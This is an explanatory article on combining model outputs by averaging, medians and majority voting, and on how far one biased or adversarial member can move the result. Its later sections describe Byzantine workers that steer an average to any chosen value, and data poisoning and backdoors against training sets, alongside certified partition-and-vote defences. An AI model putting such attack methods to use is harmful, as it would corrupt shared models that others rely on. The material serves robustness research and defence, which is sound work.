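# Combining Many Learned Models or Policies: Averaging, Majority Voting and the Influence of One Biased Member

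## What is combined, and how one member can go wrong

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models whose outputs are combined into one. Each model is a member of the ensemble, and the procedure that combines their outputs is the aggregation rule. For example, a spam filter might run five classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and follow the majority, and a forecasting system might average the temperatures from several weather models.

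The running example is a car with five controllers. Each controller receives the same camera picture and outputs a steering-wheel angle in degrees, with positive numbers to the right. The road is straight, so the correct angle is 0. Four controllers come close, with −1.0, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. The fifth always pulls to the right and outputs 8. The car has one steering wheel, so a rule has to turn the five numbers into one. The mean is 1.56, a small angle that still takes the car out of its lane if nothing corrects it. The median, the middle number when the five are in order, is 0.3.

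In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem on when a majority decides better than one person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* recounts. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, combined neural networks and reduced the error that remained after tuning a single one. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, introduced the best-known method, bagging, which draws many random samples with replacement from one training set, trains a model on each and combines the results. On the data sets Breiman tried, bagging lowered the error rate of classification trees by 6% to 77%.

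### Why people combine models

Training is a search through a large space of candidate functions for one that fits the examples. Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* gives the three usual reasons why keeping only one candidate can be a mistake.

When there is too little data, many candidates fit the examples equally well and differ only on inputs that the examples do not cover. For example, a hundred kilometres of driving recorded on dry roads cannot show which controllers cope with rain. Combining all the candidates lowers the risk of relying on a bad one.

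Training a neural network can also end at different solutions depending on the starting point. The network improves by small steps and, even with more data, can stop where no small step helps although a better solution exists further away. Combining the solutions from several runs may give a result closer to the truth than any one of them.

Finally, the models may be unable to represent the truth. A decision tree, for example, tests one measurement at a time, so it can only approximate a slanted boundary between two categories with a staircase. A weighted sum of several trees can form a much finer staircase than one tree of the same size.

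Dietterich (2002), in *Ensemble Learning*, connects these reasons to the two standard types of error, noise and bias. Too little data and unlucky training runs produce noise (measured as variance), which varies at random from member to member and so cancels when many are combined. Models that cannot represent the truth produce bias, which pushes consistently in one direction. An ensemble can also reduce bias, but only where its members err in different directions or the weights make one member's error offset another's.

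Hans and Udluft, in *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied the three reasons to agents that learn by acting. They trained a network to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart. Training ran in repeated rounds, each building on the one before. Even with about 60,000 observations, which they judged enough to rule out a shortage of data, an occasional round produced a controller that dropped the pole, though the rounds before and after it could produce good ones. With one network, success therefore depends partly on the round at which training happens to stop.

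Combining models works only if the members are both accurate and diverse, a condition Dietterich credits to Hansen and Salamon. A classifier counts as accurate if it beats random guessing, and two classifiers are diverse if they make different errors on new inputs. Three identical classifiers make the same errors, so a vote among them changes nothing. Making members more diverse can also make them less accurate. In one project that Dietterich describes, an ensemble of 32 neural networks, built from 8 different subsets of 119 input features and 4 network sizes, matched human experts at finding volcanoes on Venus. But when other researchers tried a similar method on sonar data, removing even a few features damaged the individual networks so badly that their vote was poor as well.

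### Policies, rewards and Q-functions

The steering controllers are policies. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. The state is the agent's situation (for the car, its speed and its position in the lane), and the action is what the agent does next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and feedback. The feedback is a number, called the reward, that follows each action.

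Rewards often come late. A bad turn of the wheel costs nothing for a second or two, until the car leaves its lane. For this reason many methods estimate the long-run reward of an action as well as the immediate one, and the function that holds these estimates is the Q-function. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, for a policy π, as

$$Q_{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

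The formula gives the average total reward for starting in state s, taking action a, and following the policy π from then on. The reward for the first step is r₀, the reward for the next is r₁, and so on. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all chance outcomes, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the car earns 0 for every step in its lane and −1 when it leaves, which ends the drive. Hans and Udluft used the same rewards for their falling pole, with γ at 0.95. With that γ, an action that puts the car off the road ten steps later has a Q-value of about −0.60, and one that does so fifty steps later has a Q-value of about −0.08. The agent picks the action with the highest value, but it has only an estimate of the true Q-function. In an ensemble, each member has its own estimate, and a rule can combine these estimates, among other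 things.

### What a member hands over

The form of the members' output fixes which rules are possible.

- A label or a chosen action, such as "spam" or "steer left". The rule can count how many members gave each answer.
- A ranking of the options from best to worst. The rule can give points by position, as some elections do.
- A probability for every option, such as 70% left, 20% straight on and 10% right. The rule can average the probabilities or multiply them.
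- A score for every option, on a scale that may differ from member to member. Q-values are scores, and so are the outputs of a reward model, a trained model that grades outputs and stands in for human judgement during training.
- A real-valued vector, which is a list of numbers such as a steering angle and a brake pressure. Two members almost never output exactly the same numbers, so counting identical answers fails. The rule needs a mean, a median or some measure of distance.
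- A text. Two texts can give the same answer in different words, and two sentences have no average. The rule has to choose one text, extract a short answer that it can count, or combine the members' probabilities for each next word.

Breiman's bagging averages the models' outputs when they are numbers and takes a vote when they are categories.

A member's output can be converted to a less informative form, but not back. Q-values determine a ranking, and a ranking determines a single choice, but the choice alone doesn't show how close the runner-up was. Hans and Udluft use this conversion. Majority voting over final actions works even for members that have no Q-function or define it differently from one another, while averaging Q-functions requires every member to have one and the values to mean the same thing. However, voting gives a member with a strong preference the same weight as one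 that is nearly indifferent.

### Four ways to be a bad member

A noisy member's errors vary in size and have no preferred direction. This is the mildest case, since the other members' errors tend to offset them.

A biased member is wrong in the same direction every time. The fifth controller, for example, may have hardly any noise and still put the car in the ditch, because taking more samples of its output only repeats the same error.

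Another member may have outputs on a different numerical scale. This fault is easy to miss because the member may still favour sensible actions. Suppose the car can go left or right around an obstacle. Four Q-functions each rate left higher by 1 point. The fifth was trained with rewards a hundred times larger and rates right higher by 10 points. That is 0.1 on the others' scale, the weakest preference of the five. Yet the average of the Q-values favours right by 1.2 points, because (10 − 4) / 5 = 1.2, while a majority vote picks left, four to one.

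An adversarial member, also called Byzantine in computer science, can output anything, including the most damaging value. The cause need not be malicious, since a broken sensor or a corrupted file can produce absurd numbers just as a hacker can. The most damaging output depends on the rule for combining members. For a plain average it is an enormous number, and for a rule that discards extreme values it is a number just inside the cut-off. Because the adversarial case assumes the worst output, a guarantee against one adversarial member also covers one member that is noisy, biased or on the wrong scale.

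An outlier is an output that lies far from the others, whether or not it is correct. If four controllers miss a child on the road and the fifth swerves, the fifth is the outlier and the only one that is correct. A rule that uses only the outputs cannot distinguish this case from that of the controller that pulls to the right. Every rule that protects against odd members will sometimes overrule a correct one.

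### Two questions for every rule

A combination rule has to be judged both on how much noise it removes and on how far one member can move the result, because either goal is easy to meet alone. For example, a rule that ignores the controllers and always outputs 0 is immune to every bad member, but it drives straight on when the road bends.

A standard statistical measure of influence is the breakdown point, the smallest share of members that can move the combined result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the concept to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and the simple version for a finite list of numbers to papers by David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. To find the breakdown point of a list, one replaces first one number, then two, and so on, with any values at all, until some choice of replacements can push the result past every limit. The breakdown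 point is the number of replacements divided by the length of the list.

Here is the experiment on the five steering commands. The top row shows what happens when the fifth controller is healthy.

| Five commands, in order (degrees) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| −1.0, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 8 | 1.56 | 0.3 |
| −1.0, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 80 | 15.96 | 0.3 |
| −1.0, −0.4, 0.3, 80, 80 | 31.78 | 0.3 |
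| −1.0, −0.4, 80, 80, 80 | 47.72 | 80 |

A single bad command among the five can move the mean arbitrarily far, because the mean shifts by a fifth of any change in that command. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/5. The median stays at 0.3 whether the fifth command is 8 or 80, and even if a second command is also 80. If three of the five commands are bad, the middle one is itself bad and the median can also be moved arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 3/5. For n members, the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, and Davies and Gather give the median's as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. As n grows, the mean's approaches 0 and the median's approaches 1/2.

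Some authors count differently. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) reports the largest share of bad values that a rule withstands, which is 2/5 for the median and 0 for the mean. This report gives the smallest share that does the damage, so its figure of 3/5 for the median is consistent with that paper's 2/5.

No sensible rule for real numbers does better than the median on this measure. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves this for every rule where adding the same number to all the inputs adds that number to the output. Suppose three of six commands are raised by a large number L. Subtracting L from all six then gives the original list with the other three commands lowered by L. The rule's outputs on these two altered lists differ by exactly L, so they cannot both stay near its output on the original list as L grows.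 Altering half the members can therefore always move the output of such a rule arbitrarily far.

Two limitations of the breakdown point matter for ensembles. It reflects only unlimited damage. In the table, the biased fifth controller moves the median from 0.2 to 0.3, an effect that the breakdown point of 3/5 does not capture. If the healthy members disagreed more widely, moving the median one place in the order would shift it by a larger angle.

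The breakdown point also loses its meaning when outputs have a fixed range. Davies and Gather note that knowing the possible values in advance can raise it to 1. If the car's software limits every command to between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right, the result stays within that range however many controllers are bad. But one bad controller can still shift the mean of five by up to 12 degrees, a fifth of the 60-degree range, which is enough to cause a crash. The useful figure for such outputs is the largest shift one member can cause or, for labels, where distance has no meaning, whether one member can change the winner.

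## Averaging: how noise cancels and one member's bias gets through

A mean of n members adds together 1/n of each member's output. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel, and an error that the other members don't offset shifts the mean by 1/n of its size.

### The error of an average

Suppose n members estimate the same number, such as the correct steering angle. Each output is the correct value plus noise, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s (roughly the size of a typical error). The noise is independent, meaning that one member's error carries no information about another's. One member also adds a constant bias b to everything it outputs. The error of the average is then

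$$\frac{b}{n} + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_n}{n}$$

where e₁ to eₙ are the members' noise. The bias part, b/n, is the same on every occasion. The noise part varies. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the n noise terms has a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. Because the noise has a mean of zero, it neither adds to the bias nor reduces it in the long run, and the expected squared error is simply

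$$\frac{b^2}{n^2} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Suppose each steering controller has noise of 1 degree, so a single clean controller has a typical error of 1 degree. The table gives the typical error of the average, which is the square root of the formula.

| Bias of one member (degrees) | Average of 5 | Average of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 1.66 | 0.38 |
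| 25 | 5.02 | 1.02 |

With five members, the average becomes worse than one clean member when b²/25 + s²/5 exceeds s², which happens when b is above about 4.5s. For n members the threshold is s√(n(n − 1)), or about 24.5s for 25 members, so a larger ensemble can tolerate a larger bias in one member.

The threshold is much lower if someone can identify and remove the biased member. The average of the other four controllers has an expected squared error of s²/4, and the average of all five is worse than that once b exceeds about 1.1s. So if one controller has a bias of 2 degrees, the average of all five is still better than any one clean controller, but worse than the average of the other four.

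The formula assumes that only one member has the bias and that the members' errors are independent. If a fifth of the members share the bias, the bias term is b²/25 however many members there are, and adding more only reduces noise. For errors with a correlation of ρ between any two members, Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, give the noise term as (1 + ρ(n − 1))s²/n. This equals s²/n when ρ is 0 and s², the same as for a single member, when ρ is 1.

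### Disagreement and error

The formula above describes what happens over many occasions. An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994, the ambiguity decomposition, holds exactly on every single occasion and needs no assumptions about noise. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, state it for a correct value y and members' outputs q₁ to qₙ with mean q̄:

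$$(\bar q - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - \bar q)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their variance around the average. Here is the calculation for the five controllers, including the faulty one, where their mean is 1.56 and the correct angle is 0.

| Output (degrees) | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
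|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.00 | 6.55 |
| −0.4 | 0.16 | 3.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 64.00 | 41.47 |
| Mean of the column | 13.21 | 10.78 |

The difference between 13.21 and 10.78 is 2.43, which is 1.56 squared.

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the identity in a few lines. It writes each member's error as the error of the average plus the member's difference from the average. Squaring this sum gives the square of each piece plus a cross term, which disappears when one averages over the members because differences from a mean add up to zero. The members' mean squared error therefore equals the squared error of the average plus the spread, and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the identity. The same proof covers weighted averages, as long as the weights add up to 1.

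An ensemble whose members disagree more can have a less accurate average. In the table, the faulty controller accounts for more than three quarters of the spread, but also for nearly all of the mean squared error. If its output goes from 8 to 80, the spread rises from about 11 to about 1,026, and the squared error of the average rises from 2.4 to 255. For this reason, Wood and colleagues argue for trading diversity off against the members' own accuracy rather than maximising it.

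They also warn that people often wrongly cite the decomposition as the reason all ensembles work. It holds for squared error with a mean, and changing either one breaks it. For example, if five members output 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3 and the truth is 0, the members' mean squared error is 5.4. The mean of the outputs is 1.8, with a squared error of 3.24. The median is 3, with a squared error of 9, which is worse than the members' average error. The mean can't do worse than that average. Wood and colleagues found similar decompositions for some other error measures, but each needs its own kind of average.

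### Better than the average member

A spread can't be negative, so the ambiguity decomposition guarantees that the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' mean squared error. Jensen's inequality gives a weaker guarantee for every convex loss, which is that the loss of the average is at most the average of the members' losses. A loss is a function that turns an error into a penalty, and it is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Squared error and absolute error are convex, and so is the log loss, the usual penalty for probability forecasts. In the example, the average has an absolute error of 1.56, while the members' absolute errors average 2.12.

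Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, proved that each additional member helps, on average, whenever the loss is convex and the members are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that their order makes no difference, for example because nobody knows which ones are good. Suppose an engineer can't tell the five controllers apart and picks some at random. The expected squared error is 13.2 with one controller, 6.5 with two, 4.2 with three, 3.1 with four, and 2.4 with all five. An engineer who knows which controller is faulty can average the other four and get a squared error of 0.0025. The theorem is thus a good reason to include members of unknown quality, but not to keep a member known to be bad.

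The result is different when the loss is the number of wrong answers, which is not convex. Mattei and Garreau show that, under some technical conditions, good ensembles keep getting better as they grow and bad ones keep getting worse. They trained a neural network to tell melanomas from a harmless kind of skin growth, and made an ensemble by switching off random parts of the network in each run. The log loss fell steadily as they added members, but the accuracy over all the test images showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble gets right and fell on those it gets wrong, because averaging more members brought the ensemble closer to the very large ensemble's answer in both cases.

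### Worse than the best member

The guarantee is only that the average's loss is no higher than the members' average loss. The average can still do worse than the best member, and a single bad member makes the guarantee easy to meet by raising the members' average loss. The mean of the five controllers meets it by a wide margin, yet its error of 1.56 degrees is larger than that of each of the four healthy controllers.

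*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) proves a guarantee with a similar weakness for estimates of how groups of people vote. If every predictor is within some distance ε of the truth, so is any weighted average of them, whereas a majority vote has no such guarantee. The weakness is that ε has to cover the worst predictor, so for the controllers it would be 8 degrees.

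The ambiguity decomposition implies that the average beats the best member exactly when the spread is larger than the gap between the members' mean squared error and the best member's squared error. In the example the gap is 13.12 and the spread is 10.78, so the average does worse. When the fifth controller is healthy and outputs 0.2, the gap is 0.38 and the spread is 0.42, so the average does better. Averaging therefore works best when the members are similar in quality but make different errors.

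*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles of five language models with their own members. The average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly. A majority vote got 72.4%, and choosing the most common answer, even without a majority, got 78.1%. The best member, identified on a separate half of the questions, got 84.7%. The convexity guarantee does not apply to votes, but these ensembles followed the same pattern, scoring above their average member and below their best.

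*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) compares models that predict which parts of a document readers pay attention to. Four weaker models, averaged and combined with a simple baseline based on position, beat the best single model combined with the same baseline. The lead was small, although its confidence interval excluded zero, and the paper describes the overall result as "at least parity, possibly a small win".

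Members of similar quality are easier to find among strong language models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) averaged such models' probability forecasts for 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. They had five models, whose individual scores were within a few points of one another, and a budget of five forecasts per question. They tried all 101 ways to divide the budget with at most three forecasts from any model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

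Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The researchers used the same questions to choose the team and to score it, which tends to inflate the winner's score, and they consider the ranking of the models more reliable than the exact figures.

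### One adversarial member controls the result

So far the bad member has had a fixed bias. An adversarial member can choose its output, and the breakdown point of 1/n shows that it can move a mean arbitrarily far. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the stronger result that it can choose exactly where the mean ends up.

They studied training that runs on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, computes a proposed change to the model's parameters from its own part of the data. A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a proposed change is a vector with one entry per parameter. A central server combines the workers' vectors V₁ to Vₙ into one, typically by averaging. Blanchard and colleagues considered every rule of the form

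$$F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_2 + \cdots + \lambda_n V_n$$

where the weights λ₁ to λₙ are fixed numbers other than zero. The plain mean has weights of 1/n. Their theorem is that a single adversarial worker can make F equal to any vector U.

To prove it, one sets F equal to U and solves for the vector that the adversarial worker must send. If that worker is number n, the answer is

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \lambda_1 V_1 - \lambda_2 V_2 - \cdots - \lambda_{n-1} V_{n-1}\right)$$

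Multiplying this by λₙ gives U minus the contributions of all the other workers. When the server adds those contributions back, only U is left.

For example, the fifth steering controller can make the car turn 30 degrees to the right. The four healthy outputs add up to −0.2, so it has to output 5 × 30 + 0.2 = 150.2 to make the mean of the five exactly 30. Even if the engineer gives it a weight of only 1% and divides the rest equally among the other four, it can output 3,004.95 and get the same result.

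The theorem makes the strong assumption that the adversary knows the rule and every other member's output, but the adversary needs this knowledge only to set the mean precisely. If the fifth controller outputs 150 without knowing what the others do, the mean is 29.96.

Setting the bad worker's weight to zero would solve the problem, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first have to find out which worker is bad. The theorem covers only weights that are fixed in advance, so it does not apply to the median, the trimmed mean or Krum (a distance-based rule from the same paper), which decide which outputs to use only after seeing them.

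A simple attack can defeat averaging. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 20 workers, and replaced the vectors from 6 of them with random numbers that had a standard deviation of 200. Averaging failed, while two rules based on medians trained the network about as well as if all the workers had been healthy. Because nearly a third of the workers were bad, the experiment is better evidence for the robustness of medians than for the power of one attacker.

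### Averaging parameters instead of outputs

Averaging the parameters of several models, rather than their outputs, produces a single new model. Model merging does this with finished models. Federated learning does it repeatedly during training. Clients such as hospitals train copies of one model on their private data, and a server averages the copies, a method called FedAvg. The convexity guarantee doesn't carry over to parameters, because a neural network's loss is not a convex function of them, and the average of two good models can be a bad one. Merging tends to work when the models start from the same pre-trained model and training has moved them in similar directions, according to *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026). The theorem on fixed weights does carry over, so one client can give the shared model any parameters it chooses, and far less interference can ruin it. Konstantin,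 Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Space*, had one of five clients send random parameters, as a broken training program might. On the task of outlining lungs in chest X-rays, FedAvg scored 0.0 out of 100 for overlap with the reference outlines, while a rule that filters out suspicious clients scored 85.7. On tumour detection in tissue slides, FedAvg got 50.4% right, about the same as guessing, and the filtering rule got only 57.5%. But with eight clients and a small network for recognising handwritten characters, FedAvg still reached 85.6%. The damage from a non-malicious fault depends heavily on the model and the task.

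### Limits on what a member can output

The theorem requires that the bad member can output any number, so it does not apply if the car's software limits every command to 30 degrees either way. For outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, replacing one member's output changes the sum by at most 1 and the mean by at most 1/n, which is 0.2 for five members and 0.04 for 25. To move the mean of 25 members by 0.1, an attacker would need to control at least three of them.

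Parameters and their updates have no natural limit on size, but a rule can impose one. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, on computers belonging to anyone who wanted to take part. The project scaled each participant's update relative to the median size of all the updates, so that nobody could dominate the average by sending an enormous one. Scaling doesn't stop a participant from sending an update of ordinary size that points in a harmful direction. The project also had a validator that tested a sample of the updates and chose which ones to include.

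A tight limit can also prevent necessary actions. Lowering the steering limit from 30 degrees to 3 would cut the largest shift that one bad controller can cause from 12 degrees to 1.2, but it would stop the controllers from swerving around a child.

Even a small shift can change a decision that depends on a threshold. Suppose five members estimate the probability that someone is on the road, and the car brakes if the mean is above 0.5. Four members output 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. If the fifth outputs 0.60, the mean is 0.58 and the car brakes. If the fifth outputs 0, the mean is 0.46 and the car drives on. The shift of 0.12 is within the 1/n limit of 0.2. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) raises the same problem for classifiers that pool their probabilities, where a combined output can stay close to the average of the honest members and still give the wrong category. The protection from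 the 1/n limit therefore depends on how far the other members' average is from the threshold.

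## Majority voting: how counting limits one member, and when one vote decides

In a majority vote, each member has one vote, however extreme its output. In the braking example, a fifth member that output 0 pulled the average below the threshold, and the car drove on. If each member instead votes to brake when its own estimate is above 0.5, three of the other four vote to brake, and the fifth cannot change the result. If the other four had split two to two, the fifth would have decided the result, so one member's influence depends on how often the others tie.

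### Condorcet's formula

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an odd number n of members each answer correctly with probability p. Their errors are independent. The majority is correct when more than half of the members are, which has the probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The symbol in large brackets is the number of ways to choose which k of the n members are correct. For five members that are each correct 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are correct is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and for all five it is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The majority is therefore correct 83.7% of the time, the sum of these three chances.

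Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the ensemble grows if each member's accuracy, p, is above 1/2, and falls towards 0 if p is below 1/2. Adding members two at a time shows why. The two new votes can change the result only if the old majority led by a single vote and both oppose it. The probability that they fix a wrong majority is proportional to (1 − p) × p², and the probability that they overturn a correct one is proportional to p × (1 − p)², so the ratio between the two is p/(1 − p). At 70% accuracy, they fix seven wrong majorities for every three correct ones they overturn. The majority's accuracy rises from 78.4% with three members to 83.7% with five, 92.2% with eleven and about 98% with 25. These figures assume independent errors, and ensembles whose members share errors gain much less.

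### One member that is always wrong

If one of the five is always wrong, the majority is correct only when at least three of the other four are, which happens 65.2% of the time. That is below the 70% accuracy of each healthy member. With eleven members, the same fault lowers the ensemble's accuracy from 92.2% to 85.0%, which is still well above 70%. When there are only two possible answers, a hostile member that cannot influence the others does the most damage by always voting for the wrong one, so these figures are also the worst case for one such member.

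The difference between the two ensembles comes from how often the faulty member's vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome because the other members are tied. Four members that are each correct 70% of the time split two to two in 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 26.5% of cases, while ten such members split five to five in only 10.3%. The faulty member settles none of these ties correctly, whereas a healthy member in its place would settle 70% of them correctly. The loss is therefore 0.7 × 26.5 = 18.5 percentage points with five members and 0.7 × 10.3 = 7.2 points with eleven.

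A biased member is usually less harmful than one that is always wrong. Suppose the fifth member votes to brake whatever the camera shows. The ensemble's accuracy is 65.2% when the road is clear and 91.6% when someone is on it, because the ensemble then needs only two correct votes from the other four members. If both situations are equally common, overall accuracy is 78.4%, the same as for three healthy members. The overall figure doesn't show most of the damage, because nearly all the extra errors are needless stops on a clear road.

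### How quickly one vote loses its influence

For an ensemble of n members, let m be half of the n − 1 others. The chance that they tie is

$$\binom{2m}{m}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^m \approx \frac{\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)^m}{\sqrt{\pi m}}$$

At 70% accuracy, 4p(1 − p) is 0.84, so every two extra members multiply the chance of a tie by 0.84 or slightly less, and that chance shrinks exponentially. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, 4p(1 − p) is 1, and the chance of a tie shrinks more slowly, as about 0.8/√n.

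| Members | Chance of a tie, others lean 70% one way | Chance of a tie, others evenly split | One member's share of an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.5% | 37.5% | 20% |
| 11 | 10.3% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| 25 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 4% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 8.0% | 1.0% |

The last column gives 1/n, the most that one member can shift an average of outputs between 0 and 1. In a large vote on an easy question, one member has far less influence than that. On a question that splits the members evenly, one vote has more influence than 1/n, and with 101 members it has eight times as much. One member's output shifts an average every time, while its vote usually has no effect but occasionally decides the result. An even split is a sign that the question is hard for the members, so a bad member's vote decides the result most often where the ensemble is already weakest.

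### The margin as a guarantee

After a vote, the count shows whether one member could have changed the result. The margin is the number of votes by which the winning answer leads the runner-up. A member that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the margin by two, so the result survives any f changed votes when the margin exceeds 2f. For example, a vote of 17 to 8 has a margin of 9. Four switches leave it at 13 to 12, and a fifth reverses the result. If a member that would have voted for the winner crashes and casts no vote, the margin falls by only one.

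In an ensemble of five, no single member can change a result of four to one or five to none by switching its vote, but one member of the majority can reverse a result of three to two. A result that no single member can change can still be wrong. If four controllers miss a child and the fifth votes to brake, the ensemble does not brake, even if any one of the four switches its vote.

### Certificates against corrupted training data

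A large margin does not protect a majority vote when one fault can change many votes at once. Data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data, can cause such a fault. In bagging, each member's random sample has about a 63% chance of containing any given example, so a single corrupted example can reach most of the members.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoided this by giving each training example to exactly one member. Their method has three steps.

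1. A hash function, a fixed recipe that turns data into a number, assigns each example to one of k groups. For images they added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by k. The number must depend on the example alone. If a program dealt out the examples in order of arrival instead, one insertion at the front would move all the later ones into different groups.
2. One classifier trains on each group. The order of the examples and the random seed are fixed, so the same group always produces the same classifier.
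3. The k classifiers vote, and the most common answer wins even if it has less than half of the votes (a plurality). In a tie, the category with the lower number wins.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one group and therefore at most one vote. Half the margin, rounded down, is a certificate, meaning a number of insertions and deletions that provably cannot change the answer for that input. If the runner-up would win a tie, the margin must first be reduced by 1. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly in another group. The certificate holds whatever the bad examples contain, because it assumes that the attacker fully controls any member trained on even one of them.

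Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, all small colour photographs in ten categories. The median certificate in the table is the largest number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Members | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
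|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

More members permit larger certificates, up to k/2, but leave each member with less data to learn from. With 3,000 members on MNIST, each sees about 20 digits. On photographs, which need more examples, going from 50 to 250 members made both the accuracy and the median certificate worse. A guarantee covering nine examples out of 50,000 is also weak. It becomes much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels, because every member can then learn from all the images without their labels. With that version, 1,000 members classified 89.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, with a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

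Half the margin can understate the protection, because one bad label often isn't enough to change a member's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces the lower bound with the true number of labels an attacker would have to change. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several members. A poisoned example can then affect several votes, but the certificate doesn't count any that were already for the runner-up as losses to the winner.

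*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with N training examples can withstand more than about N/n bad ones. Splitting the data into groups of about n examples gives N/n members, and the certificate grows in proportion to their number. If the conjecture holds, partitioning and voting is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the members use the most data-efficient learner. There may then be little to gain from cleverer voting rules, and better certificates would have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

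According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors (hidden patterns that make a model misclassify any input containing them) if the attacker can plant them only through the training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, where examples are linked rather than independent. The method still requires that no item can affect which group another item goes to.

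In federated learning, *CARVY-FL* (2026) groups clients instead of examples. Each client belongs to at most one group, each group trains a model, and the models vote, so a malicious client can change at most one vote. This limit holds even if the malicious client is never identified, whereas filtering rules rely on detecting unusual updates, which an attacker can disguise.

People also use these ensembles against far more poisoning than the certificate covers. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) chose 15 members as the best compromise between accuracy and protection. The attacker's chosen misclassification occurred less than 1% of the time at poisoning rates up to 15%, and 28% of the time at a rate of 40%. An ensemble of 15 can certify at most seven changed examples, so the good results at the lower rates were observed only for the attacks tested and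 are not guaranteed.

### When most members are wrong

In the MNIST experiment with 3,000 members, one member was correct only 49.5% of the time, but the vote was correct 93.4% of the time. With ten categories, members can be correct less than half the time as long as they choose the correct category more often than any other, because the wrong votes are spread across the other categories.

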